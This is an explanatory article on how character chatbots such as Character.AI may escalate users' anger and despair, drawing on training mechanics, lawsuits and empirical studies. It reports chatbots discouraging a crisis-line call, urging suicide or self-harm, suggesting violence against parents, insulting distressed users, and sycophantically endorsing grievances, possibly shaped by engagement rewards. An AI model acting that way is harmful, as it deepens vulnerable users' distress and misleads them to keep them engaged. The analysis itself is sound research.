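# Why role-play chatbots escalate users' anger and despair, and what their training data has to do with it

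## How character chatbots are built and what they are accused of

A character chatbot is a language model set up to speak as one persona in open-ended conversation. A language model is a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. The persona can be a celebrity, a cartoon villain, a girlfriend, a therapist or somebody the user invented. People sometimes come to these characters angry or hopeless, and the replies can make things worse. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) describes a chat about suicide in which journalists from the news site Futurism told a character presented as an angel that they wanted to seek help from humans. The character answered as though insulted and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line.

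Escalation here means that a user's anger or despair intensifies during a conversation, partly because of the chatbot's replies. The journalists were testing the chatbot and were not in despair, so their exchange shows only the chatbot's contribution.

The service they were testing, Character.AI, is also the subject of most of the family lawsuits described below. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Users have made millions of characters there, including imitation parents and therapists and one called "the goth". Michigan Public (2024) describes such services as popular with teenagers and preteens. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company, cites published estimates of more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat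 a month, or about 100 minutes per user per month, a little over three minutes a day. Use must vary widely, because one of the teenagers in the lawsuits wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without his character.

### From internet text to a reply

Developers train the underlying model in two rounds. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text from everything before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for a prediction is −log P(actual next token | all the text before it), with the natural logarithm. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

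That penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is kind or wise. If furious posts in the collection usually get furious answers, a model is penalized less for predicting a furious answer than a calm one.

A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and makes a poor conversation partner. Post-training, the second round, fixes this, usually in two steps. Developers first train the model on example dialogues, with the same guessing task as before but only on conversations of the kind they want. Then they bring in a reward model, a separate model trained to score replies. It learns its scores from examples of better and worse replies, and whoever supplies those examples decides what "better" means. They could be the judgments of crisis counsellors. They could equally be records of which replies kept users typing. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more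 likely, typically by maximising

score of the reply − β × (distance from the model as it was before this step)

where β is a number that the developers choose. A small β lets the chatbot chase the score a long way from its earlier behaviour.

All of this happens before anyone uses the chatbot. The persona is added afterwards through a character card, a written description that the software places in the model's input before the conversation. On Character.AI, a character's creator supplies a name, a description and example dialogue. The card does not change the model's internal numbers, so the same model can play a pirate for one user and a psychologist for another at the same time.

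When the user sends a message, the software combines the card, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model continues that text. The Kentucky Attorney General likewise describes Character.AI as predicting what the persona would say next from its "definition" and the chat history. The model generally carries nothing else over between turns, so its earlier replies become part of the evidence for what sort of conversation it is continuing. If a character agrees in its third reply that the user's parents are monsters, the fourth reply continues a text in which the character holds that view, and a sudden change of heart is unlikely.

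In the last step, the software draws a reply from the probabilities the model produces. Suppose, for illustration, that replies urging revenge have a combined probability of 5% after each angry message. A single draw then has a 95% chance of avoiding them, but over 40 such turns the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. This calculation treats the turns as independent, but they are not, because the first bad reply joins the history and makes another more likely. Some systems draw several candidate replies and show the one that a reward model scores highest. Many also let the user discard a reply and ask for another, so the user helps select the replies too.

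The three suspected causes of escalation act at different stages of this process. Conversation data from internet forums would act mainly in pretraining, and again in post-training if developers took example dialogues from the same forums. A reward for engagement, meaning for keeping people talking, would act through the reward model, both when it helps train the chatbot and when it picks among candidate replies. Pressure to stay in character comes from the character card during the conversation, though developers can strengthen it beforehand by rewarding replies that fit the persona.

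Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If forum data is the cause, a pretrained model should escalate even before any reward training. If the engagement reward is the cause, escalation should grow during post-training. If the persona is the cause, the same model should escalate less without the character card. The causes can also combine, and feeding the conversation history back to the model would magnify the effect of any of them.

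### What Kentucky alleges

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, along with Shazeer and De Freitas. It was the first lawsuit by a US state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman alleges that the product "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation" and that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The claims rest mostly on consumer-protection and privacy law. Kentucky is seeking a court order against deceptive practices, $2,000 for each wilful violation, and the profits.

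The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint bears directly on the suspected causes. It alleges that the company created a risk of harmful output by using models trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", though it does not single out forums. It also alleges that the company collected engagement metrics, behavioural cues and users' emotional disclosures, and used them to train and improve its model. If true, this would put something like an engagement signal inside the training loop. But the complaint does not describe the method, which could be anything from filtering out bad chats to rewarding long ones. The complaint also quotes Shazeer, the company's founder, predicting in January 2023 that the product would be very helpful to people who are "lonely or depressed", the users for whom escalation is most dangerous.

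The January version had many passages blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, and *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters report, describes its examples. Kentucky alleges that in 2025 one chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm, and that another insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and gave them dangerous advice. In March 2025 a user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them over mental illness and urged them towards suicide.

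The first chatbot went along with the user's mood, whereas the other two attacked the user. Training that favours agreeable replies might explain the first but would not easily explain the insults, which look more like a hostile persona or the style of a nasty comment thread. Nobody outside the case can check this because, as Horwitz notes, the circumstances of the chats are unclear. A character card describing a bully could help explain the insults, but it would hardly excuse a service that showed them to a distressed child.

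Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing. The company has said it prioritises its users' safety. In November 2025 it closed open-ended chat to under-18s, but Kentucky alleges that children can get round this restriction with a false birthdate. Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it played no part in developing the products.

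### A case of anger and a case of despair

The best-known anger case began in December 2024, when the family of an autistic 17-year-old sued in federal court in Texas. The family alleged that chatbots on Character.AI encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that he could kill his parents for limiting his screen time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). The alleged replies escalated an ordinary family conflict into talk of killing. The family's lawyers wrote that a preference for "overtly sensational and violent responses" was inherent in the product's "underlying data and design". Data and design are two of the three suspected causes, but no court ever tested the lawyers' claim.

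The case involving despair is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's retelling of her account, his parents saw his mental health decline steeply within a month or two after he started using the app. He withdrew to his bedroom and started having trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with a character and that they both became depressed when they were apart. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot allegedly echoed them.

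The order of events fits Garcia's claim that the chatbot drove the decline. It also fits the possibility that the boy was already becoming ill and spent more and more time with the character as a result, and both explanations could be true. His journal entry shows that he believed the character shared his despair. A program that predicts what a lovesick character would write next can easily give that impression.

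A Colorado suit concerns the death of a 13-year-old girl. The CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which the Kentucky complaint cites, reported that she had mentioned her intention to end her life 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help for her.

### How far the lawsuits can be trusted as evidence

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets published on an app maker's website. Garcia's case came closest to testing the question. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product in the legal sense. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned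 defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The defects she cited were the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, neither of which involves how the model was trained.

The parties then settled, and Garcia's case ended on 15 October 2026. The Texas case ended six days later with no ruling on its merits. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and because the cases settled, no evidence about the company's training data or reward model was presented at trial.

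Lawsuits also tend to come from the most extreme conversations. If one user in a million had a conversation this bad in a given month, 20 million users would have 20 a month, or 240 a year, which is far more than enough to account for the allegations. The complaints would look the same even if the true rate were a thousand times higher.

Journalists' tests help a little because the testers did not start from an injured user. Dupré reports that shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found a large number of characters devoted to suicide. Some had profiles that advertised skill in "suicide prevention" but led users into role-play that romanticised suicide. The behaviour was not hard to find at that time. In October 2026, Oberoi tried to reproduce what Kentucky describes and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). The company had added safeguards by then,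 which may well be why. But this was one reporter's attempt, and because chatbot replies are drawn at random, a few clean conversations cannot rule out an uncommon failure.

Even a complete and authentic transcript does not show why a chatbot wrote a cruel sentence. The sentence could come from forum text used in pretraining, from training that rewarded holding users' attention, from a character card that called for cruelty, or from chance in sampling that the conversation history then amplified. The transcript may also omit the card or the replies that the user discarded. To separate these causes, someone has to rerun the conversation with one factor changed at a time, which requires access to the model at different stages of training.

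That access is now changing hands at Character.AI. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the stated causes were debts of more than $50 million and high development costs, so the bankruptcy does not establish whether the claims in the lawsuits are true.

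On 2 December, Character.ai named the winning bidders in its bankruptcy auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the platform and its AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the intellectual property. The platform will keep running. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale before the auction, over the privacy of children's data. The attorneys general say the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

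## Mirroring, amplification and endorsement

The families' lawsuits describe the chatbots' behavior in fairly loose terms. They allege that one chatbot echoed a boy's suicidal thoughts and that another encouraged violence. Words like these cover several kinds of reply, and a fix for one kind might not work for another.

Mirroring means replying with the same emotion the user shows, at equal or lower intensity. Amplification means replying with more emotional intensity than the user shows. Endorsement means agreeing, in any tone, with the user's account of who is to blame or how hopeless things are. Validation, which is easy to confuse with endorsement, means acknowledging that a feeling is understandable without agreeing with the conclusion the user has drawn from it.

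### One angry message and one despairing message

One invented user writes, "My sister told the whole table I'd lost my job. She did it to humiliate me and I'm furious." Another writes, "I failed the exam again. I'm useless and nothing is ever going to change."

| Kind of reply | To the angry user | To the despairing user |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | "Ugh, that makes me angry too." | "Oh no. That makes me sad too." |
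| Amplification | "I am SHAKING. That's the most disgusting thing I've heard all year!" | "I'm in tears. This is devastating, I can hardly bear to read it." |
| Endorsement | "Yes, she did it to humiliate you. She picked her moment." | "That's probably true. After this many attempts it isn't going to change." |
| Validation | "Having that announced over dinner would sting. I can see why you're furious." | "Failing again after all that work is crushing. I can see why it feels as if nothing will change." |

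The endorsing replies are quite calm, so software that looked only for heated words would not flag them, but they state the user's guess as fact. The chatbot has only the user's account of the family dinner, which can't establish what the sister intended, and it has even less evidence about how the next exam will go. With despair, a few words can make the difference. Removing "it feels as if" from "it feels as if nothing will change" turns validation into endorsement.

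Real replies mix these behaviours, and a single sentence can both amplify and endorse. Some harmful replies fit none of the labels. Kentucky's complaint alleges that chatbots insulted distressed users, which is neither matching the user's mood nor agreeing with a grievance. Validation may leave a user as upset as before, while de-escalation means that the emotion falls after the reply and the user has more room to choose what to do. To de-escalate with the angry user, the chatbot might ask whether the sister knew the job loss was a secret.

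People seem to have some sense of these differences. Svikhnushina and Pu (2020) interviewed 18 people in October 2019 for *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, asking how an emotionally aware chatbot should respond to them. The interviewees wanted the chatbot to return their happiness, meet sadness with compassion and interest, and disengage when they were angry. One suggested that it should threaten to switch itself off if the user didn't calm down. But none of them had used an open-ended chatbot, and someone who asks for a chatbot to disengage in an interview may feel differently during an argument.

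### Thirty thousand screenshots

For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected over 30,000 screenshots of chats that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chats came from Character.AI, Replika (an app that offers a virtual friend or partner) and similar services. An image-reading model turned the screenshots into text with about 90% accuracy. The median chat was five turns long.

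A classifier trained on Reddit comments then scored every turn from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions, including anger, sadness and joy. The score measures the classifier's confidence that the emotion is present, not how intense it is, so a flat "I am angry with you" could score as high as a page of shouting. This limitation applies to all the emotion results below.

The researchers fitted a line that predicts the emotion in the chatbot's reply from the emotion in the user's preceding message, allowing for differences between chats. The slope was 0.113 for anger, 0.166 for sadness and 0.333 for joy. If a user's anger score goes up by 0.5, the reply's anger score goes up by about 0.06 on average. The slope for joy was about three times the slope for anger, which is at least in the direction the 2019 interviewees wanted.

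Other tests also suggested that the chatbots were following the user's mood. A reply had the same strongest emotion as the message before it far more often than expected by chance. A chatbot's emotions also rose and fell more closely with those of its own user than with those of a randomly chosen user. Chatbots could influence users too, but users were the first to show seven of the eight emotions strongly.

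To test how chatbots respond to spikes in emotion, Chu and colleagues found the first turn in each chat where a user's score for some emotion passed 0.5, and compared the chatbot's reply with that chatbot's own average. The replies scored above average for every emotion, and the result for anger was many times stronger than statistical significance requires. The researchers conclude that chatbots "synchronize with and amplify affective signals".

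The numbers support "synchronize" much better than "amplify". To amplify anger, a chatbot has to be angrier than the user, and the spike test doesn't compare their scores. Suppose a chatbot averages 0.05 for anger and its user's score jumps to 0.80. A reply at 0.07 counts as a rise, even though it is less than a tenth as angry as the user, and across thousands of chats a rise that small becomes highly statistically significant.

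A later version of the paper gives the size of the rise, which is small. After a user's anger spiked, the chatbot's anger was 0.019 above its average for that chat. The equivalent rises were 0.052 for sadness and 0.084 for joy. Over whole chats, the chatbots scored 0.076 lower than their users on anger and 0.064 lower on disgust. These gaps are too small to show that the chatbots had a calming influence, since even the larger one, for anger, falls just short of what the paper counts as a "small" effect.

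The case against amplification is weaker for despair. The earlier version found that chatbots expressed slightly more sadness than their users, while the later one found no clear difference. Neither version measured hopelessness, which is not among the eight emotions.

The low slope and the lower average anger together point to mirroring. A slope below 1 alone would not rule out amplification, because a chatbot that was always furious would have a slope of zero. Errors in the classifier's scores also tend to pull a slope towards zero, so the real coupling is probably stronger than 0.113. An average can also hide a minority of chats that went very differently. In one published example, a user swears at a character, which screams in rage and demands to know what the user's problem is.

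### Playing along

Chu and colleagues also used an OpenAI moderation tool to find user messages with extreme harassment, sexual content, violence or self-harm, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to sort the chatbots' replies into five groups. Chatbots "played along" with about 45% of the harassment and roughly 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages. Polite refusals made up less than 10% of replies to these messages. For self-harm messages, about 12% of replies were polite refusals and about 27% were incoherent or gave no answer.

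These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels were right only 61.3% of the time on 100 replies that two people labelled by hand. Playing along is also a much broader category than endorsement. A character can join in a sword fight, as the user wanted, without agreeing with anybody's real grievance.

Still, the examples include replies that any emotion score would miss. One user wrote that it was funny to laugh at minorities, and the chatbot totally agreed. Another wrote that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night. The chatbot answered "Goodbye", which contains almost no emotion for a classifier to detect.

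The big problem with this dataset is that users chose what to post. People share screenshots that are funny or shocking, and the researchers found that humour was the most prominent theme in the comments under the harmful ones. Many of the "angry" users were presumably provoking a character for an audience. We can therefore infer very little about ordinary use from the finding that 26.78% of the chats contained extreme content.

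This bias could push the comparison between mirroring and amplification either way. A chatbot's angry outburst makes a good screenshot, so amplification should be over-represented, which would make finding little of it here more convincing. But a user hurling abuse for fun also makes a good screenshot, and the chatbot would look restrained by comparison. Five-turn snippets also can't show a slow build-up; detecting one requires audits of much longer conversations.

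### What weak mirroring could do: an illustration

A slope of 0.113 sounds harmless. Whether it is depends on what happens when the user reads the reply and answers it, and a toy model helps to show why. Let the user's distress be a number where 0 is calm and 1 is extreme, and suppose that

bot = b × user

next user level = 0.7 × user + 0.5 × bot + 0.1

The number b is how strongly the chatbot's emotion follows the user's. The 0.7 means that 70% of the user's distress carries over to the next turn. The 0.5 is how strongly the chatbot's emotion affects the user's, and the 0.1 is new distress from the rest of the user's life. These three numbers are invented for illustration.

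Start with a very angry user at 0.9 and set b to 0.113. The chatbot's anger is then about 0.10, and the user's next level is 0.63 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.78. The turn after that gives 0.69, and then 0.62. The user is cooling down, but towards what? Putting the two equations together gives

next user level = (0.7 + 0.5b) × user + 0.1

and the level stops changing when it equals 0.1 / (0.3 − 0.5b), provided b is below 0.6. The last column of the table shows how long it takes for half of a flare-up above that resting level to fade.

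| b | What the chatbot does | User settles at | Turns for half a flare-up to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Gets more soothing as the user gets more upset | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0 | Shows no emotional response | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 0.113 | Mirrors at the slope measured for anger | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 0.166 | Mirrors at the slope measured for sadness | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | Mirrors strongly | Never settles | Never |

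With the anger slope from the screenshots, the user's distress levels off instead of spiraling, but it stays about 23% higher than with an emotionally flat chatbot for as long as the conversation continues. Partial mirroring can therefore keep distress elevated without producing the kind of dramatic transcript that ends up in a lawsuit.

With strong mirroring (b = 0.7), the user's distress grows without limit in the equations, even though the chatbot is always less upset than the user and so never amplifies anything by the definition above. Starting from 0.33, the user's distress passes 1 on the sixth turn. A real person's distress has a ceiling, so the user would get stuck near it.

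The tipping point of 0.6 depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the chatbot's emotion affected a user twice as strongly (1.0 instead of 0.5), the tipping point would fall to 0.3. A slope averaged over thousands of chats could therefore be safe for most users but dangerous for a few who are very attached to their character.

The model also leaves out endorsement, which could escalate a user's feelings even when the reply expresses no emotion. If a chatbot calmly confirms that the sister meant to humiliate the user, the user has less reason to let the matter go. If this raised the carry-over from 0.7 to 0.8 while b stayed at zero, the user would settle at 0.50, which is worse than mirroring at either measured slope. Whether real endorsement has an effect that large is unknown, but the possibility is a good reason to measure agreement separately from tone.

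### Friend and therapist

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested how a persona changes a model's answers. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice, and had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer each one three times. The model answered once with no persona, once with a short instruction saying it was the poster's close friend, and once with a short instruction saying it was the poster's licensed therapist. Everything else stayed the same, so differences between the three answers come from the persona or from chance in sampling.

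Two other language models scored the replies, about 9,000 in all, on nine behaviours. For each behaviour the judges first decided whether it was present, then graded it from 1 to 4. A statistical analysis of which behaviours tend to occur together sorted the nine into three groups:

- Soothe: validating the emotion, calming the person, and affirming their worth.
- Reframe: offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, and pushing back on a judgment of blame.
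- Endorse: agreeing with the user's view of causes and motives, agreeing about who did wrong, and raising the emotional intensity.

Soothe and Endorse were almost uncorrelated (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a warm, comforting reply was about as likely as any other to confirm the user's worst interpretation.

Both personas made the replies more soothing than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. A standard deviation is the typical spread between replies, so these are moderate shifts. The friend also endorsed more than the default (+0.21) and reframed slightly less (−0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22). The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to agree about causes or motives, and 7 points more likely to agree about wrongdoing.

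Venting posts drew more endorsement than requests for advice, and the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist was also wider for venting posts. This is a problem for character chatbots because a furious user may well be venting to one that plays a friend.

Amplification, or heated language, was less common. The judges found it in 18.6% of replies, with no reliable difference between the personas. That figure is probably too high for amplification as defined here, because the lowest grade on the scale covers replies that only match the user's intensity. The example given for that grade is "That sounds frustrating", which is mirroring at most. The endorsement counts have a similar problem, because an example in the judges' instructions gave the lowest endorsement grade to a reply that only restated the user's view and attributed it to the user. The comparison between friend and therapist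 should still hold, since the same scale applied to both.

In an earlier run with the older GPT-5.3 and differently worded personas, the friend again endorsed and amplified more than the default, and the therapist less. Both effects were larger in that run, but the model and the wording both differed, so it's unclear which was responsible.

### Who notices endorsement?

Chi and colleagues then had two raters with clinical training score 60 of the replies, and 94 ordinary American adults rate a set of 90 that included those 60. By majority vote, the ordinary raters caught 60% of the cases of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, and 86% of the cases of soothing.

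That 60% is 18 of 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Endorsement is hard to identify, partly because it is sometimes the right response. Someone whose employer really did cheat them deserves to hear that it was wrong, but a reply becomes a problem when it treats an uncertain interpretation as settled.

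The ordinary raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They correctly guessed which persona had written a reply more often than chance, but they didn't mark the friend down for agreeing too much. A company that tests its chatbot by asking people whether the replies are helpful could easily miss this problem, and a reward model trained on such ratings would be unlikely to penalise it.

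These findings tentatively suggest that calm agreement is a bigger worry than heated language. The study covers single replies to Reddit posts, so it can't show whether endorsement builds up over a conversation, and it didn't measure how the replies affected anyone's mood. The ordinary raters were also reading about other people's troubles. People reading replies about their own troubles might be better, or much worse, at spotting one that takes their side too readily.

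### Calm agreement in companion apps

GPT-5.6 with a one-line persona is quite different from a companion app. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika itself in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. A language model played the users, including people with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. It also played an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women over their own lack of romantic success.

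Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's 1,674 replies and caring in 20.7%, while anger was the main emotion in under 1%. Yet 15.2% of the replies were harmful according to the study's automated labelling, often because they mirrored or normalised something dangerous. The share was 31.2% when the incel character talked about violence. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not rates for ordinary users. But they do show that a chatbot can often give harmful replies while almost never sounding angry.

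Evidence from real users is more limited. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the screenshot study, examined about 47,000 turns of conversation with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1. It coded emotional validation separately from agreement with users' beliefs. When users expressed inner distress, Character.AI was about 11 percentage points more likely than either of the others to validate the feeling, and 5 to 7 points more likely to agree with the user's beliefs. Only the validation gap with GPT-4.1 passed the study's stricter statistical test.

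The Character.AI figures come from 98 conversations donated by 47 users. The researchers excluded role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which was sensible for studying real people's disclosures but left out many of the scenes in which a character has the most reason to share the user's anger or despair.

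## What an escalating chatbot does to the user

The studies of screenshots and personas measured only what chatbots write. The feedback model relies on the assumption that users take on a chatbot's emotion, but that assumption could be wrong. A furious person might calm down faster after ranting to someone who agrees, and a lonely person might be better off with a gloomy companion than with none.

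Sadness tends to make people withdraw, whereas anger readies them to confront somebody, so an angry conversation with a chatbot may also harm people who never used it.

### Does venting relieve anger?

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants to test the common belief that letting anger out gets rid of it. The review grouped activities by whether they lower physical arousal (deep breathing, meditation, yoga) or raise it (running, hitting a punchbag, screaming into a pillow), and examined their effects on anger, hostility and aggression.

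Calming activities reduced these by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.82). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did a calming activity ended up less angry than about 74% of the people who didn't. The average effect of arousing activities was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

On average, then, venting in these forms neither reduced anger nor increased it, though individual results ranged from large reductions to even larger increases. These findings don't directly support the premise that a heated reply must make an angry user angrier. They also apply only loosely to chatbots, because the arousing activities were mostly physical, and punching a bag is quite different from typing to a character that takes your side.

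The participants most like an angry chatbot user are those the experimenters provoked, for instance by insulting an essay they had written. For them, calming activities had a smaller effect, 0.22 standard deviations, and the confidence interval just reached zero. That estimate comes from only 18 results, compared with 265 for unprovoked people. Still, it's a reason not to expect too much from a soothing reply during an argument.

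Kjærvik and Bushman based their review on a theory by the psychologists Schachter and Singer, in which an emotion consists of bodily arousal and the label a person gives it after looking around for an explanation. Amplification would act mainly on the arousal, while endorsement would act on the label by confirming the user's explanation. The review covers arousal and leaves out treatments that work purely on how people interpret events, because earlier reviews had already found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduces anger. That therapy gets people to question their interpretations, and a chatbot that endorses every grievance does nearly the opposite.

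### What agreement does to a quarrel

The evidence on endorsement is much better. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in 11 AI models. It found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. For example, if humans affirmed users' actions 40% of the time, the models would do so about 60% of the time.

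One of the questions came from a person who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the most popular answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, praised the person's intention to clean up and regretted that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. In an earlier version of the paper, covering two experiments and 1,604 people, they reported that participants felt 25% more strongly that they were right and were 28% less likely to attempt a repair. The participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

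These experiments are the strongest evidence that endorsement does harm. The experimenters controlled which kind of AI people got, so stubborn people seeking out agreeable chatbots can't explain the result. But the experiments measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and someone can refuse to apologise without getting any angrier. They also tested short exchanges, not months with a character. A character might do more harm, because Chi and colleagues found more endorsement when a model played a friend.

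Users may well experience this kind of agreement as comfort. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in Australia who used role-play companions. One had disagreed with a friend, and a character reassured them that their view "was not as wrong as my friend said it was". The interviewee described this as a good thing, but we can't tell whether it was without hearing the friend's side.

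Another interviewee vented to a character with a harsh persona, which answered with increasingly toxic messages that "fueled" their anger. They said the character stayed "in my head" afterwards and made them more likely to be blunt with people who crossed a line. But the same interviewee also said that talking to a character calmed them down, and that they were happier than they used to be. One person's recollections are weak evidence, but they suggest that the choice of character matters.

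### Despair and co-rumination

Friends who talk about a problem usually help each other, but sometimes they go over it again and again, speculate about what caused it and what will go wrong next, and dwell on how bad it feels. The psychologist Amanda Rose named this co-rumination in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), for which she surveyed about 600 American schoolchildren. Those who co-ruminated more reported closer friendships, but also more depression and anxiety.

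Those two findings explain why co-rumination is hard to notice while it is happening, since it feels like intimacy. They also fit the despairing user who has failed another exam. A character that asks how awful it was, agrees that nothing will change and asks again the next evening could feel like the only one who understands. Unlike a human friend, a chatbot never gets tired, changes the subject or has to go to bed.

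Rose surveyed the children only once, however, so her study can't rule out that unhappy children simply have more to talk about. It is also a guess that the idea extends from pairs of friends to a person and a chatbot. Tireless listening alone isn't co-rumination, either. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees praised a character for never tiring of offering tips and solutions, which give a user something to do besides dwell on the problem.

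### Are companion users worse off?

The largest study of character chatbot users is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared chat logs containing 464,687 messages. The well-being score averaged answers to six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

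About 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for chatting. Their well-being was lower than that of other users who chatted as intensively. The gap (a coefficient of −0.48) was about as big as the gap between single people and people in relationships (−0.47). Companionship was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their characters or from their logs.

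Among those who named companionship as their main purpose, the gap was wider for people who used the chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them. But this pattern did not show up clearly with the other measures of companionship. And heavier use in general went with higher well-being in the survey data, which doesn't fit the simple claim that character chatbots make people miserable.

Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' research answered the survey once, so the study can't establish whether the chatbots lowered anyone's well-being or whether unhappy people turned to them for company. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. Stanford University (2026), where several of them work, nonetheless announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

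Some of their results point towards the second. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them. In a model that accounts for the size of that circle, but no longer for how intensively people chatted, the gap shrinks to −0.22 and is barely statistically significant. Having few people to talk to could therefore explain part of the chatbot's apparent effect.

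Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that helps separate cause from effect by tracking adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people seemed to turn to chatbots for companionship, which in turn seemed to make them lonelier. If both are true, the survey's gap reflects both effects, and loneliness and chatbot companionship could reinforce each other.

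*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit users who had companion chatbots with control groups. The effects depended heavily on context, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. That is plausible, and it makes a single verdict on companion chatbots seem of little use.

Many users report comfort. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, users described emotional support, better moods and less loneliness, while others, or sometimes the same people, complained of overuse, dependence and withdrawal from friends. I see no good reason to dismiss the comfort as an illusion.

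 Feeling better during a chat is a real benefit, even if it fades afterwards.

### Two weeks with friends, lovers and villains

The second part of Deng and colleagues' study is the best test so far of whether the type of character matters. They built an imitation of Character.AI with 500 popular characters, running on GPT-4.1, and recruited 102 adults who already used such apps to chat for seven days and then stop for seven. On each chatting day, participants rated their mood with emojis when they logged in and again after five and ten minutes. They filled in a standard depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two.

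The researchers grouped the participants by how depressed, lonely and socially anxious they were at the outset. Mentors and supportive friends improved mood in every group, by 0.25 to 0.75 points on the emoji scale. The results for antagonists and romantic partners were more mixed:

| Group (number of people) | Mood change with an antagonist | Mood change with a romantic companion |
|---|---|---|
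| Healthy (57) | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Mainly anxious (12) | +0.80 | +0.82 |
| Mildly distressed (10) | +1.17 | 0.00 |
| Depressed, lonely and anxious (23) | +0.31 | −0.12 |

Mood rose with antagonists in all four groups, and the only fall in the table was with romantic companions. This is a reason to doubt that hostile characters are the dangerous ones. Users can enjoy sparring with a villain, and a villain doesn't ask them to believe that it loves them.

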